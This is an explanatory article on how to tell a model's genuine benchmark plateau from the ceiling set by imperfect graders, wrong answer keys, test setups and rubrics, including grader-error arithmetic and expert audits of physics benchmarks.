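# How to tell a model's real plateau from the ceiling of its grader or benchmark

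## What a plateau is and where it can come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. When a new model gets more items right than the last one did, people usually take it as progress. When scores stop rising over several models in a row, or over many steps in the training of a single model, they have reached a plateau. The models may have stopped improving, or the benchmark may no longer be able to measure the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

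### From item to score

Suppose a benchmark contains the item "At standard atmospheric pressure, at what temperature does water boil, in kelvins?" The benchmark's makers have stored 373.15 as the reference answer, also called the label or key. The benchmark treats the reference answer as correct, even if it is wrong. The item reaches the model through a setup, or harness, which includes the instructions around the question, any tools the model may use, the time limit, and the software that carries text back and forth. The model replies "about 373 K".

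A grader then decides whether the reply earns the point. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. A program that looks for the exact string "373.15" rejects the reply, while one with a tolerance of one kelvin accepts it, as most chemistry teachers probably would. For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of software tests that run the model's code and check what it does. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can fail when a valid answer takes a form that nobody foresaw. Evaluators check the other graders against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

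The LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, falls between the two. *Open Rubric System* (2026) traces the idea to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. An LLM judge can grade far more free text than a panel of experts could, but it may give different verdicts on the same answer on different days. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, therefore advises evaluators to check a judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

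Unlike a question about the boiling point of water, a request for a legal memo or a research plan has many right answers. Evaluators therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria, often with weights, that the grader uses to score the answer. A rubric breaks an overall impression of quality into smaller questions, such as whether the memo cites the governing statute and whether it deals with the obvious counterargument.

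With or without a rubric, a judge can score answers pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise scoring, it marks one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, gives a typical instruction to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as central to collecting preferences for training, and pointwise scoring as the method for uses that need an absolute mark, such as grading students' work. The choice matters for plateaus because a pointwise scale has a maximum. Once two answers both earn a 10, their scores can't separate them. A pairwise judge can still pick one, but its choice doesn't show whether either answer is good.

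A model's answers also vary from run to run, so evaluators often let it try each item several times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k is the share of items that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model tries each of two items four times, and gets the first right every time and the second right once. Its mean@4 is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its pass@4 is 100%. If the next model also gets the first item right every time but solves the second three times, mean@4 rises to 87.5% while pass@4 stays at 100%. Because a curve can be flat on one measure while rising on the other, a reported plateau is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was plotted.

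An average score can be used to estimate two different things. NIST, the American standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A flat curve is direct evidence only about benchmark accuracy.

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a benchmark's items or solutions during training. It raises scores, but it also makes a plateau harder to interpret. A model that has memorised the answer key can earn points on items that no model could pass by solving them, including items whose key is wrong. Its result then no longer shows the highest score a model could reach without memorisation.

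### Stagnation, saturation and a true limit

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), a survey of 60 benchmarks, distinguishes stagnation from saturation. A benchmark has stagnated when its top models are statistically tied, meaning that the gaps between their scores are no larger than chance could produce. It is saturated when those scores are also close to the ceiling.

The largest gap that still counts as a tie depends mostly on the number of items. With 500 items and two models near 80%, the usual formula for sampling error, which treats the two scores as independent, gives about five percentage points. Scores of 79% and 82% on such a benchmark therefore count as tied, even if one model is actually better.

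The ceiling is the highest score that a fully capable model could expect from a given benchmark and grader. It can be well below 100%. If a few items have wrong answer keys, a model that answers everything correctly loses those points. Hardly anyone knows a benchmark's ceiling in advance, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in. This is practical, but it puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. Leaderboard scores alone can show that the top models are tied, but not what kept them from scoring higher. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart because good estimates of noise and ceilings are lacking.

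Stagnation and saturation describe a set of scores, while a true limit is a property of the models, which cannot do more of what the benchmark is supposed to measure even under a fair test. If five models tie at 40% on sound items with a sound grader, they have reached a true limit, at least for now. Akhtar and colleagues treat a tight cluster at a low score as stagnation that a new kind of model may break, as reasoning models and models with tools have done before. But if the models tie because the grader is too erratic to separate them, they may differ a good deal in ability.

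A benchmark can saturate without being defective. If it is valid and the top models cluster near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. Their scores then level off because they have little left to get right on that test, though they may still be improving quickly on harder work.

### Six sources of a plateau

The simplest source of a plateau is the model itself. For example, five successive models might each get about 40% of twelve-digit multiplication problems right without a calculator, and a check by hand might confirm that all the rejected answers are wrong.

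The test setup can limit every model to the same score. If a task takes forty minutes of computing but the test software ends each run after thirty, every model fails, including those whose programs would have worked. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, scores differed by six percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. NAAIMES warns of less obvious setup problems, such as default settings that fail to bring out an ability the model has, or a provider that serves the model in a degraded form.

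A plateau can also come from broken items, whose question, reference answer or tests are defective, so that failing them is weak evidence about the model's ability. For example, if an item asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Sydney", a model that answers "Canberra" loses the point, and so will every better model. A few broken items can matter a great deal when the question is about high reliability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example from its work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. If broken tasks or wrong labels hold scores on a benchmark at 98%, the estimated horizon at 99% reliability is zero for every model, however good.

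Benchmark items can also be too easy, even when they have no errors. METR estimates a model's ability by finding which tasks it can do and which it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the estimate of its time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported.

A grader can make mistakes even when the benchmark item is sound. In a false rejection, it marks a correct answer wrong, for example because it fails to match the model's "one half" to the reference answer 0.5. In a false acceptance, it marks a wrong answer correct, which can raise a weak model's score and narrow the gap between it and a strong model. Both errors flatten the curve, because false rejections lower the top and false acceptances raise the bottom.

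A rubric or scoring scale can have a ceiling even if the grader applies it perfectly. For example, a rubric for complaint letters might have five criteria, including the name of the product and the date of purchase. Two letters that meet all five both score five out of five, even if one is far more persuasive. The rubric only separates bad letters from adequate ones, which may have been enough for the models available when it was written.

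The last source of a plateau is missing feedback in training. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Suppose a model is being trained to write short stories, and the scoring program gives full marks to any story with a beginning, a middle and an end. Soon every story gets full marks, and nothing in the training favours a good story over a passable one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said in November 2026 that reinforcement learning has less to learn from when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the verdict takes a long time to arrive, as with the choice of a new research direction.

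This case has features of both a real plateau and an artefact of grading. The storytelling model has stopped improving, and an excellent outside test would confirm it. But the cause is a grader, and the model might improve again with a better one. Anyone diagnosing a plateau therefore has to ask what would end it as well as whether it is real.

A plateau often has several causes at once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found unclear task instructions, tasks with random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the 53-point gain came from the grader, the tasks or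 the setup, so the case shows how much these problems can lower a score together but not which one lowered it most.

### Why the difference matters

Developers use capability scores to decide what to release and with which safeguards, and a false ceiling makes a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI describes tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. But OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that hard or impossible tasks in the original SWE-bench led to systematic underestimates of that ability. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed whether the model crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for automating AI research. That policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Outsiders can't always check the evaluations behind such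 judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluation suites.

False ceilings may soon matter more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The main measure under discussion is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before any later training and needs no grader. Pachocki's limits would also draw on other measurements. If one of them were a benchmark with a false ceiling below the limit, no model's score would reach the limit, however capable the model became.

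## The arithmetic of imperfect answer keys and graders

A benchmark score depends on both the model's accuracy and the grader's. If we know how often the grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, we can calculate the score a perfect model would get on average and how much of a real improvement will show up in the score.

### From true accuracy to observed score

Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of items it really answers correctly. Let s be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Of all the model's answers, a fraction s·a are correct and accepted, and a fraction f·(1 − a) are wrong and accepted. The observed score p is their sum:

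p = s·a + f·(1 − a)

A model that gets everything right has a = 1, so its expected score is s, which is the ceiling. False acceptances don't affect the ceiling, because a perfect model gives the grader no wrong answers to accept. A model that gets everything wrong has an expected score of f. True accuracies from 0 to 100% therefore correspond to expected scores between f and s, and any real gain in accuracy is multiplied by s − f in the expected score.

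Take a grader with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, which rejects one correct answer in ten and accepts one wrong answer in twenty. Solving the formula for a gives

a = (p − f)/(s − f)

so an observed 80% means a true accuracy of 0.75/0.85, or about 88%. If a model improves from a true 88% to a true 98%, its observed score goes from 79.8% to 88.3%, and a ten-point gain shows as 8.5 points. The distortion is worse for anyone who counts errors. The model now makes a sixth as many mistakes as before, but its observed failures have fallen only from about 20% to 12%. On a leaderboard it seems to have twelve points left to gain, when it really has two.

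The inverted formula comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an imperfect grader raises low scores and lowers high ones. The two errors cancel when a = f/(f + 1 − s), which is a true accuracy of one third for the grader above. Their example is a more lenient judge, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30, whose errors cancel at 75%. Under that judge, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60% and one with 95% scores 87%, so a 45-point gap shrinks to 27 points.

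Correcting the score removes this bias but doesn't restore the lost precision, because dividing by s − f also magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of about 1.7 for the lenient judge. The values of s and f are also estimates, from a calibration set of hand-marked answers. For the lenient judge and an observed score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 hand-marked answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points, even if the test is unlimited in size. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect a difference of two or three points between successive models.

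### When the key is wrong

Wrong answer keys cause grading errors on the same items every time. If a share b of the items have wrong keys and the grader is otherwise perfect, a model that answers every item correctly scores about 1 − b, or 95% when 5% of the keys are wrong. Adding the imperfect grader from the first example lowers the ceiling to 0.95 × 0.90 plus a small contribution from false acceptances, or about 86%.

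*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates wrong keys and ambiguous questions from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". This grading fault lowers s in the formula, while a wrong key adds to b. A programmer can fix the number format once for the whole benchmark, but somebody who knows the subject has to check each suspect key.

Wrong answer keys don't necessarily change which model comes first. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on medical questions. Removing 125 questions with suspect keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order only for two models that had been tied. A language model flagged the suspect keys, and it may have flagged some correct ones because it made the same mistakes as the other models.

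The ceiling is only about 1 − b because a model can match a wrong key. If a model is right on all the sound items and matches the key on a share m of the broken ones, it scores 1 − b + b·m. If 10% of the keys are wrong and a model scores 96%, m must be at least 60%. Lucky guesses can't easily explain that, because guessing on four-option questions matches the key about a quarter of the time, which would bring the score to 92.5%. A model that knows the right answer and picks it would match less often. The model may have memorised the keys, the grader may accept answers that don't match the key, or b may be smaller than estimated.

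### Questions with no single right answer

Six of ten people who read an online comment might label its emotion annoyance, and the other four anger. If the benchmark picks one of their labels at random as the reference answer, a model given only the text does best by always answering "annoyance", which has a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the smallest possible error on such an item, called the Bayes error, is one minus the share of people who choose the most popular label.

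The limit depends on how the benchmark sets its reference answer. If the benchmark instead used the majority vote of a large group, the answer would be "annoyance" every time, and a model could score 100% on the same comment.

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a related limit. It starts from entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the label still is once the text is known. In plain words, the more uncertainty remains, the more often any predictor must be wrong. In symbols:

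H ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1)

Here H is the entropy of the label given the text, e is the predictor's error rate and K is the number of possible labels. The term h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For the comment above, H is 0.97 bits. If annoyance and anger are the only labels, the last term vanishes and e must be at least 40%, the same as the Bayes error. If there are seven labels, the same entropy only implies an error of at least about 14%, because opinions could be spread over seven labels in a way that has the same entropy but is easier to guess. Fano's bound always holds, but it is often well below the lowest error a predictor could achieve.

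Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied these tools to GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 short texts with emotion labels. The main results rest on the Bayes error, and Fano's inequality gives a looser bound. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a widely used classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita's firmest conclusion is that at least about 33% of this error, or roughly 13 percentage points, would remain with any model. The ceiling for this test is therefore at most about 87%.

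How far below 87% the ceiling lies is much less certain. Inoshita's estimates of the irreducible share ran from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the statistical method. A value above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the theoretical optimum, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that something in the estimate is wrong. The estimates are uncertain because GoEmotions has only three or four annotators per text. If opinion on a text is really split 70 to 30, three annotators will still all agree 37% of the time, and the data will then show no ambiguity. Careless labelling has the opposite effect, because one annotator's mistake looks like real ambiguity.

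The same data contain a small plateau. Three of the four classifiers trained on the task had error rates between 38.2% and 38.8%, even though one used a larger network. By one estimate they were all at the ceiling, but by the most cautious estimate a better model could still remove about 60% of their error.

In object recognition, people who draw boxes around the objects in a picture also disagree about what to box and where the edges are. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, estimated how much this disagreement limits a model's score. They took 5,000 images from the LVIS dataset that two people had labelled independently, and treated one person's boxes as the model's output and the other's as the answer key, assigning the roles at random. They scored the result with mean average precision, the field's usual measure, which rewards finding each object, naming it correctly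 and placing the box well. People scored between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100 against each other, and the best model they considered scored 66.8.

Disagreement between annotators can explain a plateau on LVIS, but probably not on the document-layout and chest X-ray datasets that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also studied. On document layouts, they put the limit at 80 to 84, while the best model scored about 50. On chest X-rays, the limit was 44 to 50 and the best model scored 31. These two limits are less direct, because they come from a regression on a different measure of agreement, but the gaps are large. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that models now have enough capacity for current object-detection problems, which is a broad conclusion to draw from LVIS and doesn't fit these other results well.

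### Expert agreement as a shortcut

The limit for LVIS is the agreement between two people, and a model can exceed it. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst themselves note that this could happen if most annotators follow the same convention and the model learns it.

A simpler case shows why. Two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran a large set of simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* and found that models could beat human agreement, especially when the annotators were noisy.

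The best-known use of the shortcut in AI evaluation is for GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. In a post on an NYU research group's site, one of GPQA's makers proposed expert agreement as an estimate of the ceiling. Experts answering questions written by others in their field chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, they described a mistake of their own when they reviewed the question. Counting those questions as sound adds about 9 points (a quarter of 35%) and raises the estimate to 74%. According to the post, gains above 74% no longer simply mean that a model is better at hard science questions.

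Current models score far above 74% on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most evaluators use. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard with 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped updating the leaderboard because the scores are saturated. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also describes GPQA as clearly saturated.

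However, the two figures cover different sets of questions. The 74% comes from the extended set, which contains everything the question writers submitted. Diamond contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. This filter removes most flawed questions. If experts could only guess at a flawed four-option question, both would pick the keyed answer about one time in sixteen. The NYU post estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, probably near the top of that range, and explicitly treated Diamond scores above 74% as evidence of ability. A score of 95% on Diamond therefore doesn't refute the estimate for the extended set, but it does show that 74% was never a usable ceiling for Diamond, the set that people run.

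Artificial Analysis says that experts with PhDs score 65% on the 198 Diamond questions, but that figure also comes from the unfiltered set.

Whether the flat top of the Diamond leaderboard reflects the models or the benchmark depends on how many flawed questions the filter left in. The NYU post suggests that there are few, but this is an intuition, not a measurement. If correct answers were marked wrong on seven of the 198 questions, the ceiling would be 96.5%, just above the best reported score, and the top models would have essentially no sound questions left to get right. If only one or two questions were flawed, even the best model would still be getting several sound ones wrong.

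Even for the extended set, 74% is a doubtful ceiling, because it still treats some of the experts' mistakes as flaws in the questions. The figure corrects only for mistakes that the experts noticed and described, and they presumably made others. An expert who gets a sound question wrong lowers the experts' average, but a model that knows the answer still gets the point and would lose it only if the question were flawed. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gets the adjustment backwards, describing it as discounting questions that experts had identified as flawed.

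*ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, shows that experts' average score can be far below a benchmark's ceiling. Eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, almost the same as the GPQA figure. But on 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the keyed answer. On the 414 questions that two or three of them got wrong, they picked different wrong options 77.5% of the time, whereas a second valid answer would have drawn them to the same option. Treating 73.3% as the ceiling would therefore have mistaken gaps in individual chemists' knowledge for flaws in the questions.

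A model can also score above the share of sound questions without having seen the key. The NYU post discusses a quantum physics question whose keyed answer contained a wrong coefficient. A physicist could still tell which option the writer intended, because it satisfied general conditions that any correct answer must meet. Typing errors and common misconceptions are predictable too. The post suggests that past the ceiling, rising scores will increasingly come from models getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

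### The numbers that have to be measured

We can calculate the ceiling from s, f and b, but algebra can't supply their values, and scores alone don't reveal b. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) screened models' answers statistically for signs of wrong keys and flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Typically, weaker models had answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option other than the key. Either a wrong key or a convincing wrong option would produce this pattern, and it takes someone who knows the subject to tell which it is.

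The values of s and f may also change from one model to the next, which is a more serious problem for interpreting a plateau. For example, true accuracy might rise from 80% to 90% while s falls from 0.95 to 0.85 because the grader handles the new model's answer format less well. If f stays at 0.05, both models score exactly 77%, and correcting both scores with the same s and f would not recover the ten-point gain.

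Lee and colleagues' correction can reuse one calibration set for many models if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was about 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same s and f widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

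On the mathematics questions, the judge treated the two models more alike and the models were almost exactly tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 about nine points behind.

Measuring s and f separately for each model is one remedy, but it requires new hand-marked answers every time a model comes out. It also works poorly when the judge is this weak. In biology, the interval for the difference ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the hand-marked answers and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unreliable. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true lead.

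## Expert audits of science and mathematics questions

Subject experts can usually find out why a grader rejected a model's answer. In an expert audit, they check each answer in a batch of rejections against the question and the reference answer, and record the reason it was rejected. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks this way in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* and sorted the rejections into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound item, meaning one whose question and reference answer are both correct. A grader error is the rejection of a correct answer to a sound item, and a benchmark error is a flaw in the question or the reference answer.

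Reviewers check the question and the reference answer first. If they find a defect in either, they record a benchmark error, even if the model's answer was also poor. The label therefore removes evidence against the model but doesn't prove that its answer was right. For example, if a question asks how long a ball takes to fall but doesn't give the height, no number can be correct.

### How hard exams collect wrong answers

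Researchers found wrong labels in well-known test sets long before anyone tested language models on research-level physics. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Nahum and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, flagged labels with an ensemble of language models. Correcting the errors raised models' scores, so some answers that had been marked wrong were right. Gema and colleagues made MMLU-Redux by re-annotating 5,700 questions by hand from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

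The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many fields, are much higher. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human experts and an AI system to review the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, about 29% of those questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading when compared with the published literature. The headline incorrectly applies this figure to the whole exam. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

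HLE's high error rate probably has a lot to do with how its makers chose the questions. AI World reported that they kept a question only if leading models had answered it incorrectly, and that they told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking each worked solution. Models almost always fail a question whose answer key is wrong, so this filter keeps nearly all such questions. For example, if 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail 98% of those and 10% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 49 questions with wrong keys and 95 sound ones. About a third of the exam's questions would then have wrong keys, compared with 5% of submissions. These numbers are invented, but the effect gets stronger as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound questions.

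Difficult mathematics benchmarks have errors too. A June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

### The Yale physics audit

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on the physics questions in HLE and 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, yet physicists who used such models in their own work were reporting strong results. This discrepancy led Ansari and colleagues, most of them physicists at Yale, to test GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six benchmarks, using only text questions with a definite final answer.

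Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and models are less likely to have seen these in training. CMT stands for condensed matter theory, which deals with solids, liquids and magnets.

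On HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, physics PhD students reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and failed only if every attempt was wrong. It had one attempt at each PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics question. It failed 250 of 502 questions. If the students found a benchmark error, the team dropped the question.

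On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them, and repaired the defective ones if they could. A repair could correct the reference answer or add a missing assumption, but it wasn't supposed to make the physics easier. For example, one CritPt problem was to find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins, but it didn't define the spin operators. Physicists define these operators in two ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The reviewer added the definition to the question.

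The students' verdicts on the 250 failed questions were:

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 rejections were not model errors. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders are programs that apply fixed rules. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three identical balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball resting on top, if each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6·P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer, but PHYBench's grader compares the form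 of the two expressions and gave the model zero.

The benchmark errors range from missing information to bad arithmetic. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options, but gives no distance, speed or timing. An HLE question about the apparent angles between stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) and has the reference answer −√2. The ratio can't be negative, because a cosine is never greater than 1. The correct value is 2 − √2; the question's author had the right formula but made a mistake in the last line.

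Only 12 of the 250 rejections (about 5%) were model errors, but the model wasn't necessarily right in the rest. The reviewers confirmed that its answer was right in the 95 grader errors (38%). In the 143 benchmark errors, its answer could have been right or wrong, or the question may have had no right answer. Ansari and colleagues report that the model was right in many of the cases where the reference answer was wrong, but they don't give a count.

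Specialists found defects in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, repaired 29 and dropped one. In CritPt, they had the expertise to review 56 of the 70 problems. They found defects in 21, repaired 19 and dropped two. This is a surprisingly high rate for a benchmark whose problems had received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each, according to Epoch AI. Even a long review may miss an unstated convention if the reviewers all work in the same subfield and take it for granted.

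### How much of the rise is real

GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks after the audit, but they are hard to compare directly with the earlier scores because they cover fewer questions. On four of the benchmarks, the team had dropped only questions that the model failed, which raises the average even if nothing else changes.

The last column of the table below shows the highest score that dropping questions alone could produce, calculated as if the model had earned none of its original points on those questions. The scores are mean@4, except for the original CritPt score, which is mean@5.

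| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Highest score from dropping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 17.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 41.9% |

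Dropping questions explains very little of the rise on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, but it could explain the whole rise on UGPhysics and HLE-Physics. GPT-5.6-Sol earned the equivalent of about 95 points on the original 202 HLE-Physics questions and about 91 on the 116 that remained, so its percentage rose only because the team divided by a smaller number. That is correct if the 86 dropped questions were really defective, but the HLE-Physics result then depends entirely on the reviewers' verdicts.

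Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and chose the same label 71% of the time. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled every disagreement. Even if all 22 were model errors and none was among the 12 already counted, model errors would make up 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%.

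Thirteen of those 22 disputes were on HLE-Physics. If the team put 13 questions back and gave GPT-5.6-Sol no credit for any of them, its score would fall from 78.7% to about 71%, which is still far above 47%.

However, the reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI model. Two people who read the same opinion first may agree because of it, and an AI reviewer may be too quick to accept another model's reasoning. The other 54 questions had only one human reviewer. Nobody audited the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed, so the reviewers could find errors that had lowered the model's score but not errors that had raised it.

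CMT-Benchmark is the cleanest comparison of the six. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions, reviewed them all, and used the same LLM judge and the same tools before and after. Only the questions and reference answers changed, and the score rose by 26 points. The main doubt is whether the repairs made some questions easier. One question lists four statements about a quantum model of a magnet and asks which are correct. The original reference answer was a and c, but the model chose a and b. The reviewer decided the question had left out several assumptions, added them, and changed the reference answer to a, b and c. The model then gave that answer too. The repaired question has a unique answer, but the added assumptions may also have drawn the model's attention to conditions it had overlooked.

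### Why CritPt moved so far

The largest dispute is over CritPt. The original 32.3% score comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. It sends the model's answers to a grading server maintained by CritPt's makers, who keep the reference answers secret. The Yale reviewers therefore solved the problems and used their own solutions as reference answers. With these answers and the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems under review. Repairing 19 problems and dropping two raised the score by only about five points.

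The 14 problems that nobody reviewed can't explain the gap either. If the model had failed every attempt at all 14, its 32.3% on the full set would mean it scored 40.4% on the other 56. At least 42 points of the gap must come from differences in how the two organisations ran and graded the test, including any mistakes in the official reference answers.

Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading because they had already found many false rejections on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But the setups also differed. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* describes running the original problems without an agent harness, while the Yale team gave GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 tools, which could help a great deal with long calculations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale tests either, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. As a partial check, this shows that tools may have contributed to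 GPT-5.6-Sol's rise, but something else clearly did as well.

The new reference answers could also be wrong. Each CritPt problem had a single reviewer, who could use AI tools but had to verify the result independently. If a reviewer accepted a model's mistake, answers with the same mistake would be marked correct, and the score would be too high. A separate audit, for which Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, makes this less worrying. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected set. The similar scores make it unlikely that the high scores are specific to the Yale team's methods, but they don't confirm individual reference answers, because the model, questions and judge all differed from Yale's.

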